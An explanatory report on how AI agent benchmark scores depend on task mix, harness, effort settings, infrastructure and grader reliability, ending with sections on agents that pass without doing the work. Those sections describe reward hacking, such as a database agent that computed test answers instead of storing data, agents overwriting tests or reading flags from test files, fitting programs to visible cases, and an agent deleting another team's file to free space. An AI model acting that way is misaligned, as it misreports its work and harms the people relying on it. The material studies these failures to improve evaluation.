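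Taking tasks from real life doesn't guarantee that they closely resemble the original sessions, either. SWE-bench contains real software problems, while *WildClawBench* contains 60 tasks written from scratch for OpenClaw, such as clipping the goals from a football match. Yet *WildClawBench* is 0.283 bits from the original sessions, less than half SWE-bench's distance.

### What a matching mix leaves out

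None of the four characteristics measures difficulty directly. The number of tool calls is a rough guide, but long tasks can be easy and short ones hard. For the best models on LiveClawBench, Long and colleagues found that subject area accounted for only 9.6% of the variation in scores between tasks, while a set of complications, such as damaged starting files or the need to coordinate several services, accounted for 18.6%. More than 70% remained unexplained. A suite could therefore have the right share of every kind of work and still be much easier or harder than the tasks users bring.

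RealClawBench's filters probably make the remaining tasks easier, though nobody has measured by how much. They remove or simplify tasks that depend on private services, login details, graphical programs or unstable websites, where a real agent may get stuck. They also remove failed or unclear sessions that left no result to check.

Rewriting the requests also removes some of the work of understanding the user. In one RealClawBench task, the agent has to write a script for an animated video about the chain rule. The instruction is several hundred words long and specifies where to save the file, seven scenes, the resolution and the background colour. In the real coding sessions that Slinko and colleagues collected, the first message averaged about 31 words. On LiveClawBench, agents scored 17.4 points lower on average on tasks where they had to infer an unstated goal than on other tasks. The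 two groups of tasks also differed in other ways, so clearer wording might not have removed the whole difference.

Lv and colleagues also cite their detailed instructions as evidence of realism. They check each instruction for eight signs that it is tied to a concrete workspace, such as a named folder, a required file or a limit on the result. RealClawBench's instructions contain 6.37 of the eight on average, and SWE-bench's contain 3.85. But the team had rewritten its instructions to make such details explicit, so the count partly reflects the rewriting. A better test would have compared the rewritten instructions with the original messages.

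The match on the number of user messages is similarly limited, because it describes the sessions behind the tasks, while the tested agent receives a single instruction. This difference may not affect success much. When Slinko and colleagues split 700 coding tasks into three messages each and gave them to four models, the cost roughly doubled, but the share of solved tasks showed no consistent change. However, their messages were fixed in advance, and a real user can react to what the agent has done.

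All of RealClawBench's source sessions came from employees of the organisation that ran the OpenClaw system. The later sessions show that the mix of work there was fairly stable over time, but not that it would be similar at a hospital, a shop or even another software company. Sessions from a single employer also can't show how much success rates vary between employers.

In programming, the mix of requests seems to vary a lot between products. Slinko and colleagues examined 4,782 sessions in JetBrains programming tools, focusing on those with at least three user messages. Users asked for bug fixes in 25.9% of the messages, new features in 18.9%, and explanations, plans, reviews and other help in the rest. In SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, bug fixes and new features make up 93.8% of the tasks. Three public collections of coding sessions also differed from the JetBrains data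 and from each other. In one, users mostly told the agent to run things, and in another, mostly to run things or plan. Slinko and colleagues conclude that no mix is realistic for everyone, and that a benchmark's makers should state which users they have in mind and when they measured those users' requests.

### Live websites, simulated services and merged code

Some teams have tried to make the environment more realistic, which creates its own selection problems. For *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had participants list websites they regularly used and propose tasks for them, such as making a purchase or applying for a job. The resulting 153 tasks run on 144 live websites. The agent fills in the real forms, and the test software blocks the final request that would place an order or send an application.

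This exposes agents to changing pages and anti-robot checks that a simulation would probably lack. The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed only 33.3% of the tasks, and all eight failed the same 68 tasks. These models are now old, and TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* page lists a second version with 130 tasks. The first version's designers excluded tasks that required a code sent by phone, an identity check or a payment they could not safely block. Repeated runs are also harder to interpret, because a website may change between runs. If an agent passes once and fails once, either the agent or the website could be the cause.

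Long and colleagues took the opposite approach with LiveClawBench, building 22 simulated services with working web pages and databases that keep their state. They criticise other benchmarks for "mockability bias", a preference for tasks that are easy to simulate. To counter it, they chose tasks for their complications and extended some from older benchmarks, for example by adding emails and a calendar to a flight booking. Choosing tasks this way helps show what makes agents fail, but it also means the overall score doesn't estimate how often an agent would succeed with an ordinary mix of requests.

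Companies can build a benchmark from users' sessions with their own products. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi et al., 2026) describes how Meta does this for programming. In its benchmark, Harvest, the agent receives a developer's message word for word, including unexplained internal names and abbreviations. Automated tests that fail without the requested change then check the agent's code. Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of 132 tasks.

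Harvest avoids the problem of rewritten requests, but its filters are narrow. The team kept only sessions with a single message from the developer, requests that tests could check, and code that Meta had accepted into its products. If the assistant failed and the developer gave up, the session produced no task. Harvest is therefore skewed towards work that people have already completed with an assistant's help. Meta's old tools and indexes also expire, so the benchmark has to change over time, and scores from different editions may come from different tasks. These limits are tolerable when Meta is choosing a coding model for itself. Other companies can copy the method, but they can't assume that the scores apply to them.

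### One model, several success rates

The same model can score very differently on such suites. GPT-5.4 passed about 65% of single runs on Thinkingbox and came within about a point of the leader's 58.2% on Harvest, but it passed only 6.5% on ClawBench. The suites used different harnesses as well as different tasks. On ClawBench, GPT-5.4 averaged only 13 tool calls per task and often quit early, which partly explains its low score.

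Claude Fable 5.2 passes 61.9% of its runs on ShellBench. In its November 2026 announcement, "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", Anthropic reported that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced this test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) to measure how much remote work AI can automate. Agents receive real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and a project counts as a success if the result is judged at least as good as a human professional's.

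The two percentages come from different kinds of work, judged by different standards. A ShellBench run passes if it meets every item on a task's checklist, and most of the tasks are everyday errands. An agent could meet every item for a dinner recommendation and still be unable to produce work that a client would accept in place of a professional's. The average of the two percentages, 51.6%, would apply only to someone who brought equal amounts of both kinds of work and judged each by its own standard.

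The choice of work also changes how models rank. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 are almost level, about 15 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. In Anthropic's results for the Remote Labor Index, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both score about 21%, roughly half of Fable 5.2's score. Different settings may explain some of this, because Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at high effort, while the ShellBench averages cover three effort levels. But even at their highest settings, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 are less than a point apart on ShellBench.

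A success rate depends on the tasks, the standard for success and the working conditions. These differ between users, so Fable 5.2 has no general success rate for either benchmark to measure. ShellBench is more relevant to the traveller with the receipts, and the Remote Labor Index to a firm that hires freelancers for whole projects. Even then, the traveller's own folder may be tidier or far messier than ShellBench's invented ones.

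## How much does the score depend on the software and settings of the test?

GPT-6 Astra passes 65.3% of its runs on 100 ShellBench tasks with the Pi harness and 55.4% on the same tasks with the Claude Code harness. The difference could come from the harness (the software around the model), luck, or how the team ran the test.

### Five harnesses, eighteen models

The December 2026 edition of ShellBench covers 19 models, five harnesses and three effort settings in 84,600 runs. The harnesses are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Pi, Hermes and OpenClaw, which come from other developers. The table shows the pass rates of the five models with the highest averages. Each figure combines 900 runs across the three effort settings.

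| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.6% | 60.6% | 59.6% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.1% | 63.7% |

Koc and colleagues compare how much the model and the harness affect the score, using the 18 models that ran in all five harnesses. The median gap between the best and worst model within one harness is 47.9 points, compared with 8.3 points between the best and worst harness for one model.

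The model therefore looks almost six times as important as the harness, but this depends on which models are tested. The 18 models include cheap ones such as GPT-6 Luna, which passes only 18.8% of its runs. Among the five models in the table, the median gap is 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses. Koc and colleagues warn that they picked these five by their scores, which narrows the gap between models, so the result may not apply to strong models in general. For someone choosing among these five, the harness matters about as much as the model on these tasks.

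The ranking also changes with the harness. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 7.6 points in Claude Code and trails it by 4.3 in Pi. Models don't reliably do best in their own company's harness. Of the five OpenAI models, only GPT-6 Luna did best in Codex, though all five did worst in Claude Code. Of Anthropic's three models, only Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best in Claude Code.

### Could luck produce an eight-point gap?

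Even if the five harnesses were equally good for a model, its five scores would differ by chance. The standard error of each score on these tasks is √(W/900), where W is the within-task variance. W averages 0.111 across the three-run results for all 94 pairings of model and harness, using the same method that gave 0.088 for GPT-6 Astra, so the standard error is about 1.1 points.

Luck between runs can't explain the typical gap of eight points between a model's highest and lowest scores. If five scores differed only by chance, the gap between the highest and lowest would average 2.33 standard errors, or 2.6 points here, and would exceed 3.86 standard errors, or 4.3 points, only 5% of the time. Sixteen of the 18 models have a gap larger than 4.3 points, when chance alone would produce about one. Even in the worst case, where every run is a coin toss, the gap would exceed 6.4 points only 5%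 of the time.

Some differences in the table could easily be luck, though, such as those between GPT-6 Astra's scores in the four harnesses other than Claude Code, which are within 2.9 points of each other. The evidence shows that the model did worse in Claude Code, but not which of the other four suits it best.

Some of the gaps may reflect faults that have little to do with how well the agent works. Gemini 4 Carbon failed every criterion in 13.7% of its runs in Pi and 13.1% in Claude Code, but in at most 1.3% in the other harnesses. Koc and colleagues can't tell whether the agent, the harness or the infrastructure was responsible. Without those runs, Gemini's pass rates would be about 63% in Pi and 62% in Claude Code, and its gap between harnesses would shrink from 9.6 points to about 4.5. These estimates are rough because the excluded runs may have involved harder tasks. Such failures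 don't explain GPT-6 Astra's gap, since it failed every criterion in only 0.9% of its Claude Code runs.

### What the harness controls

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, points out that a harness controls what the model sees at each step, in addition to carrying out tool calls. In the receipts task, for example, the harness determines whether the model can still see the payment ledger after opening forty receipts.

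ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out, shows how much a score can depend on what the model sees. The test compares how many actions the agent takes with how many people need. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, but only with a special test setup, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). With the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to figures from the test's organiser, ARC Prize, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

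ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses an earlier model to explain how the two harnesses differ. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. Across effort settings, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. Effort therefore mattered far more in the standard harness, and anyone who tested it in only one harness would get a misleading idea of its importance in the other.

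OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) recommends testing models with these settings because ChatGPT and Codex use them. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its argument makes sense for people who use those products. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness so that it can compare companies' models under the same conditions, and it now reports both scores. Both scores may be poor guides for a firm that has built its own harness.

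### Evidence from a second grid

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks. A program divides each task into three to seven parts and gives credit for each part the agent completes. For nine of the models, the average score varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points between harnesses. Qwen3.8-27B's score varied by 39.2 points, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode.

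Users may care more about how often an agent completes the whole task. For GLM-5.3, this rate was 13.5 points higher in OpenCode than in Codex. Yao and colleagues ran each combination of task, model and harness only once, so luck affects their results more than ShellBench's. If the within-task variance were 0.111, as on ShellBench, the highest and lowest rates among seven equally good harnesses would typically differ by about 5 points, and by more than about 8 only 5% of the time. The 13.5-point gap is well above that, but smaller gaps may be mostly luck.

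One pair of runs shows how a small omission can decide a comparison between harnesses. GPT-5.6 Luna had to collect documents from several people, one of whom had sent a revised résumé and a declaration that was still valid. In the Hermes harness, the agent downloaded only the résumé, recorded the declaration as missing and sent an unnecessary reminder. In Goose, it kept both documents. The agent in Hermes later checked the files it had selected, but this couldn't reveal that it had left one out. With only one run in each harness, we can't tell whether Hermes caused the omission or it happened by chance.

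Yao and colleagues also measured how much a buyer could gain by matching harnesses to models. They chose the best harness for each model on some tasks and tested the choices on the rest. This raised the share of fully completed tasks by only 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points over using one good harness for every model, and hardly changed the average score. The gain from matching is therefore much smaller than the gap between a model's best and worst harness, though it is still worthwhile to avoid a very poor match, such as Qwen3.8-27B in Goose.

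The harness also affects the cost. GPT-6 Astra's ShellBench runs cost an estimated $0.60 each in Pi and $1.94 in OpenClaw, and its pass rate was slightly higher in Pi.

### Effort settings change the order

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts. On ShellBench, 18 of the 19 models scored higher at their highest tested setting than at their lowest. The median change was a gain of 9.9 points, slightly more than the typical gap between harnesses.

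| Model | Lowest effort | Middle | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.1% | 63.2% | 64.3% | 62.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.6% | 61.5% | 63.5% | 61.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.4% | 61.8% | 63.0% | 61.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 50.5% | 59.5% | 66.4% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.4% | 59.4% | 56.3% | 58.7% |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks fifth at the lowest setting and first at the highest. Its score rises by 15.9 points between them, which is too large a change to be due to chance. In Pi alone, it rises from 48.7% to 70.0%. Its 2.1-point lead over GPT-6 Astra at the highest setting could be due to chance, since it is only about two standard errors. Because the score changes so much, the average of 58.8% is a poor forecast for anyone who uses the model at only one of these settings.

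Gemini 4 Carbon was the only model to do worse at the highest setting, mostly because its score in Pi fell from 61.3% to 46.0%. In Codex, its score rose from 61.0% to 64.0%. Without Pi, its average drop would be 1.3 points, which could be chance. Pi is also where Gemini had the most runs that failed every criterion. The published tables don't break those runs down by effort setting, so we can't tell whether extra reasoning hurt the model or made a technical fault more likely.

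The same setting name can mean different amounts of reasoning in different models. At the lowest setting, some models ran with reasoning switched off, while others ran at "low". OpenAI also offers settings for GPT-6.2 Astra that ShellBench didn't test. The results can show how changing the setting affects one model, but they don't compare models that reasoned for the same length of time.

### Time limits

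RealClawBench stops any run after 600 seconds, and Lv and colleagues calculated how other limits would have changed the results of 11,774 runs by 14 models. The overall pass rate was 55.8% with the 600-second limit. A limit of 300 seconds would have lowered it to 53.3% (301 fewer successes), and a limit of 900 seconds would have raised it to 56.2% (38 more).

The estimate for 900 seconds may be too low, because the test had already stopped 240 runs that might have gone on to pass. Even if every run affected by the limit had passed, the rate would have been at most 2.4 points higher. The four leading models stayed in the same order under all three limits.

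Time therefore mattered less on RealClawBench than effort or the harness did on ShellBench. This might not hold for longer jobs. The calculation assumes that the agents would have worked the same way under each limit, but an agent that knew it had only five minutes might have chosen a faster method.

### Memory, internet access and servers

The computer that runs the test can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks fixed and tried six levels of resources. The strictest level stopped any run that exceeded the recommended amount, even briefly, and the most generous had no limit.

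Removing the resource limit raised the pass rate by 6 points. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but hardly changed the pass rate, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. With more than that, the agent could use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, some models start by installing many software packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. A tight limit favours the second kind of model, so resources can change the ranking as well as the scores.

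The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where up to five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the test setups are known to match. The variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs adds to any difference caused by the setup.

Infrastructure can also affect which tasks are included in the score. OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, according to the research group Epoch AI. A model's score on the full suite could fall anywhere in a range of 4.6 percentage points, depending on how many of the 23 missing tasks it would have passed.

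Internet access made a larger difference in a test by Cursor, which makes a programming tool. On SWE-bench Pro, Cursor restricted internet access and blocked the version history, where an agent could find the published fix for a bug. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Developers normally let an agent use the internet, but a new bug has no published fix, so the restricted scores are probably a better guide to how the agents would do on new bugs.

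There is less evidence about how the servers that run the model affect the score. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but it hasn't measured the effect. Koc and colleagues tried to control for the provider, the company whose servers run the model. They left DeepSeek V4.1 Flash out of Hermes because they couldn't keep its provider the same there. Their results don't show how much a score would change with a different provider.

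### The missing run record

There is strong evidence that the score gaps between harnesses on ShellBench are larger than chance would explain, but weaker evidence that the harnesses caused them. Each harness has its own instructions, tools and software, and Koc and colleagues changed all of these together, so they can't tell which part made a difference. They also warn against reading the gaps as the causal effect of switching harness.

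They also lack a final list of the accepted runs for the December edition. Such a list would show which runs were retries, had infrastructure errors or were missing grading files. Archived results reproduce the published pass rates for 79 of the 94 model-harness pairings, including all 59 from the November edition. The other 15 can't be checked without the list.

The way a team handles crashes can change the score. Suppose 5% of runs crash in each of two harnesses, and the team repeats the crashed runs in the first but counts them as failures in the second. A model that passes 60% of completed runs would score 3 points lower in the second harness for that reason alone. Koc and colleagues don't report any such inconsistency, but outsiders can't rule it out.

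### When a deployed agent changes

An office that updates its agent can't assume that the old score still applies, even if its tasks stay the same. Going by the ShellBench averages, switching from GPT-6 Astra to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra would lower its pass rate from 60.1% to 50.5% at the lowest effort setting, but raise it from 64.3% to 66.4% at the highest.

Changing the harness could matter as much, and so could changing the prompt, since Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were sensitive to rewording. Many updates will have little effect, just as GPT-6 Astra scored about the same in four of the five harnesses, but the office can't tell in advance which updates are harmless.

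The office can check for a change by running the old and new versions on the same tasks. Given GPT-6 Astra's within-task variance, it would need about 550 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change, or five to six runs of each task in a suite of 100. At $1.10 per run, that costs about $600 per version, not counting grading. Since a hosted model can change without notice, the office may need to repeat the test even when it has changed nothing itself.

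## Does a pass mean that the work was done?

Every pass rate depends on a grader, and graders make mistakes. A false pass is a run that the grader accepts even though the agent didn't do the work, and a false failure is one that the grader rejects even though the agent did it.

### How graders go wrong

Coding benchmarks usually grade with test programs, which feed inputs to the agent's code and check the outputs. If the tests cover too few situations, faulty code passes. KernelBench, for example, asks agents to write fast routines for graphics processors and tests them on arrays of random numbers. The tests varied only the numbers, not the shape or memory layout of the arrays, so routines that would have failed on other arrays passed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that this inflated the measured share of correct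 routines by about 31 percentage points. Tests can also fail good code, for instance if they require a function name that the task never mentioned.

Other graders compare the final state of a database or a set of files with the state the task should produce. In the airline part of τ-bench, 38% of the tasks are intentionally impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. State checks also wrongly fail agents when a task has several acceptable end states and the grader accepts only one, or when the environment has changed since the benchmark's release. In the web-browser section of OSWorld, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

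Notes, replies and reports can be good in many different ways, so an LLM judge often grades them against a rubric, a list of statements that must be true of the work. The judge may accept a confident wrong answer or apply a criterion too strictly. In WebArena, the judge accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A".

Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on such faults and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. They checked whether only an agent with the intended skill could complete each task, and whether the grader's result matched the real outcome. Seven benchmarks had faults on the first check, and seven had faults on the second.

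| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | Up to 100% with no task solved |
| τ-bench (airline) | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | 38 points too high |
| KernelBench | Tests use one array shape and layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unchecked judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites have changed | 28 points too low |

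The SWE-Lancer and τ-bench figures show what an agent could score by exploiting the fault, while the KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from real agents. Most agents on the SWE-Lancer and τ-bench leaderboards probably gained much less than those figures. The audit describes the benchmarks as they were in 2025.

### The right restaurant and a failed run

ShellBench uses an LLM judge for 90 of its 100 tasks, and a run passes only if it meets every criterion in the rubric. In the dinner task, the user wants a short note that recommends one restaurant, rules out those that almost qualify and names the exact files behind the decision on budget and timing. The right choice is Kesar Kitchen, which has a confirmed table, has noted both allergies and accepts a voucher that is valid that evening.

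Koc and colleagues report that 828 of the 846 runs chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Another 518 met every criterion except the one on naming sources. Without that criterion, 738 runs would have passed, or 87% instead of 26%.

There is a good case for failing those 518 runs. The user asked for the files, so a note without them is incomplete. The folders contain an outdated web page and two branches of the same restaurant, and the file names would let the user quickly check that the agent had not used the outdated page or confused the branches. Without the names, the user can't tell whether the agent chose carefully or got lucky. Koc defends the strict standard by pointing out that a single missing requirement can decide whether work is ready to use.

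However, someone who followed any of those 518 notes would have had a suitable dinner at a suitable time, and many users would have been satisfied. The criterion is also stricter than the request. It requires the agent to name five sources: the group chat, the travel calendar, the record of past dinners, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers. The user left it to the agent to say which files had been decisive, so an agent that relied on only four of these and named all four would fail.

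The published counts don't separate notes that name no files, which clearly fall short of the request, from notes that name four of the five, which are much harder to call failures. In the one failed run that Koc and colleagues illustrate, Claude Opus 5.5 left out two of the required sources. The 26% is best read as the rate of full compliance with the rubric, which may be much lower than the share of notes that a user would accept.

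The same question applies to much of the benchmark, because 77 of the 100 tasks have at least one criterion about naming sources. Koc and colleagues don't report what the overall scores would be without these criteria, so a user who never asks for sources can't tell how far GPT-6 Astra's 62.5% understates its usefulness to them.

### How often do people agree with the judge?

Koc and colleagues tested the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, by having people grade a sample of its decisions without seeing its verdicts. Each decision concerned one criterion in one run. The annotators produced a usable answer for 278 of the 290 sampled decisions, either a majority view or the view of a single annotator.

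| | Annotators passed it | Annotators failed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed it | 186 | 12 | 198 |
| Judge failed it | 16 | 64 | 80 |

The judge agreed with the annotators on 250 of the 278 decisions, or 89.9%. Annotators confirmed 94% of its passes but only 80% of its failures. That agreement is respectable for single criteria, but ShellBench's score counts whole runs, and the team did not compare the judge's verdicts with the annotators' on those.

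The difference matters because errors accumulate over a rubric. The 90 judged tasks have 721 criteria, about eight each. Suppose the judge has a fixed chance of wrongly failing any criterion that the agent has met, and that its errors are independent. A flawless run then passes only if the judge gets all eight verdicts right:

| Chance of wrongly failing a met criterion | Share of flawless runs that pass |
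|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 2% | 85% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 43% |

Errors in the agent's favour accumulate less, because a faulty run passes only if the judge misses every fault. If the judge overlooks 10% of unmet criteria and wrongly fails 2% of met ones, a run with one fault passes about 9% of the time, and a run with three faults passes about 0.1% of the time.

The human check may not give the right error rate for this calculation, because Koc and colleagues chose its sample partly by verdict. The proportion of failing verdicts in the sample may therefore differ from that in the whole study. Annotators passed 202 criteria and the judge failed 16 of them, or 7.9%. At that rate, only 52% of flawless runs would pass. But if the sample over-represents failing verdicts, it also over-represents criteria that the judge wrongly failed, which would make the 7.9% too high.

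The share of wrong decisions within each verdict, pass or fail, is a better starting point. Suppose the judge passed 90% of all criteria in the study, which is roughly what an overall pass rate of 42.9% implies if a run's eight criteria fail independently. Of every 1,000 decisions, 900 would then be passes, about 55 of them wrong, and 100 would be failures, 20 of them wrong. The agents would have met about 865 criteria, and the judge would have wrongly failed 20 of those, or 2.3%. At that rate, 83% of flawless runs would pass. The agents would have missed about 135 criteria, and the judge would have wrongly passed 55 of those, or 41%, compared with 16% in the sample.

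These figures are only illustrative, because Koc and colleagues don't publish the share of criteria that the judge passed, and they stratified the sample by type of criterion. The judge's errors are probably not independent either, since a judge that misunderstands a note may get several criteria wrong. Still, the calculation shows that the raw error rates could be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction. False passes and false failures might even cancel out in the average score, although many individual verdicts would be wrong.

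A check of whole runs would avoid these assumptions. People could grade 200 runs that passed and 200 that failed, with each group chosen at random. The corrected pass rate is then

(pass rate × share of passes confirmed) + (failure rate × share of failures overturned)

If an agent scored 62.5%, and people confirmed 95% of the passes and overturned 15% of the failures, the corrected rate would be 0.625 × 0.95 + 0.375 × 0.15 = 65.0%. The standard error from checking only 400 runs would be about 1.4 points.

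The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also a contestant, finishing 1.1 points behind the leader, and its trial runs had helped to screen the tasks. A model that misunderstands a requirement while doing a task may misunderstand it the same way while grading and pass its own mistake. Koc and colleagues don't break down the human check by contestant, so there is no evidence on whether the judge favored its own runs, but a bias of a point or two would be enough to reorder the top three. A simple test would be to have another company's model grade the same runs. The team mentions combining judges from different model families instead of using one.

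### Correct but unsafe

More than half of the rubric criteria concern safety. The dinner note, for example, must not reveal a private family message the agent may have seen. Of the 40,871 runs that met every correctness criterion, 4,560 (11.2%) failed a safety criterion. If ShellBench had checked only correctness, its overall pass rate would have been about 48% instead of 43%. Among correct runs, the share with a safety failure ranged from 4.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 23.0% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

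The 11.2% is not a rate of harm, because Koc and colleagues had no way to measure how serious a violation was or how likely it was to hurt anyone. An agent can also fail some safety criteria just by leaving something out. In one task, 646 of 846 runs failed a criterion that required the plan to cover picking up a child from school. In another, 340 runs broke a rule against recommending a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or the early release of June charges. No child was left waiting and no money moved, but a user who acted on such advice could have missed the pickup or made a wrong payment.

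The judge's findings of safety failure are also less certain than its other verdicts. In the human check, annotators confirmed 81 of 84 safety passes but only 10 of 17 safety failures. With only 17 failures checked, the true share that are correct could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 78%. Many of the 4,560 runs may therefore contain nothing that a person would call a violation. The differences between models are still informative if the judge is equally strict with all of them.

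### Passes without the work

Even a grader that applies its rules perfectly can pass a run in which the agent did not do the job. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells an example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica, in which a coding agent had to speed up a simple database that saves values and returns them on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed the tests, but it no longer stored anything. The agent had noticed a pattern in the test data, so its program calculated the values that the tests expected.

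Lorica traces the failure to two gaps, and closing one would not necessarily have closed the other. The written requirements did not state that the database had to keep whatever users entered, and the tests used predictable values, unlike those real users would enter.

Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on training tasks. NIST explains that unless developers design these tasks carefully, a model can learn unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

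Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a very wide range:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
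| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With five repeats of each scenario, small differences between models mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance.

These rates don't give the share of false passes on other benchmarks, which depends on whether a task offers a shortcut and whether the grader would accept it. Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was using. This freed the space, so a check of disk space alone would have passed the agent.

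*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run for cheating. In each task, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Under ordinary instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of runs passed without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were false. In those runs, agents had searched the internet for published solutions or read the flag from the test's own files.

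Other audits of such tasks found less cheating. Kouremetis cites an earlier NIST audit that found cheating in 0.3% of the run logs from Cybench, a benchmark of this type. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested several models in 475 runs each, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Differences in models, internet access and definitions could contribute to this spread. Security tasks also reward agents for getting around barriers, so the rates may be a poor guide to how often an agent would cheat on an expense report.

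### Ninety on the examples, ten on the rest

An agent that can see some of the tests may fit its work to them without changing the grader. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or change other agents according to a written description. For most tasks, the coding agent could try its work on two visible cases and get feedback. The researchers then froze the result and ran it on six cases the coding agent had never seen.

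Of the 50 attempts to build a new agent from scratch, 11 scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases by the end of development. Those 11 averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026) describes one of them, a 2,073-line program for answering questions about databases. It recognised phrases from the two visible cases and ran queries prepared for them. It scored 96 at the end of development but failed all six unseen cases, five of them almost at once because it did not recognise the type of request.

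Fitting to the examples explains only part of the drop from 90 to 9.9. The unseen cases were designed to cover requirements that the visible ones left out, so an agent that met only some of the requirements would have lost points even if it hadn't fitted to the examples. Across all the attempts to build a new agent, 58.1% of the recorded runs on unseen cases failed a basic check, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time.

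The tasks on improving a working agent are a cleaner test, because their visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. On average, the improved agents gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and only 1.8 on the unseen ones. In the most extreme example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a program that looked for keywords in each request and followed a prepared plan for that type of task. It gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the unseen ones.

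People can also overfit a benchmark without cheating. A developer who tries twenty versions of a prompt on the same hundred tasks and keeps the best one is partly selecting for luck and for quirks of those tasks. Koc and colleagues have designated only 20 of ShellBench's tasks for public release, which makes it harder to tune an agent to the rest.

### What the remedies fix

Two quick trials expose many faulty graders. The first is to run an agent that does nothing and check that it fails, which would have revealed the problem in τ-bench. The second is to submit a known good solution and check that it passes, which would have revealed the broken website tasks in OSWorld. Benchmark makers have to repeat the second trial from time to time if the tasks depend on anything that can change.

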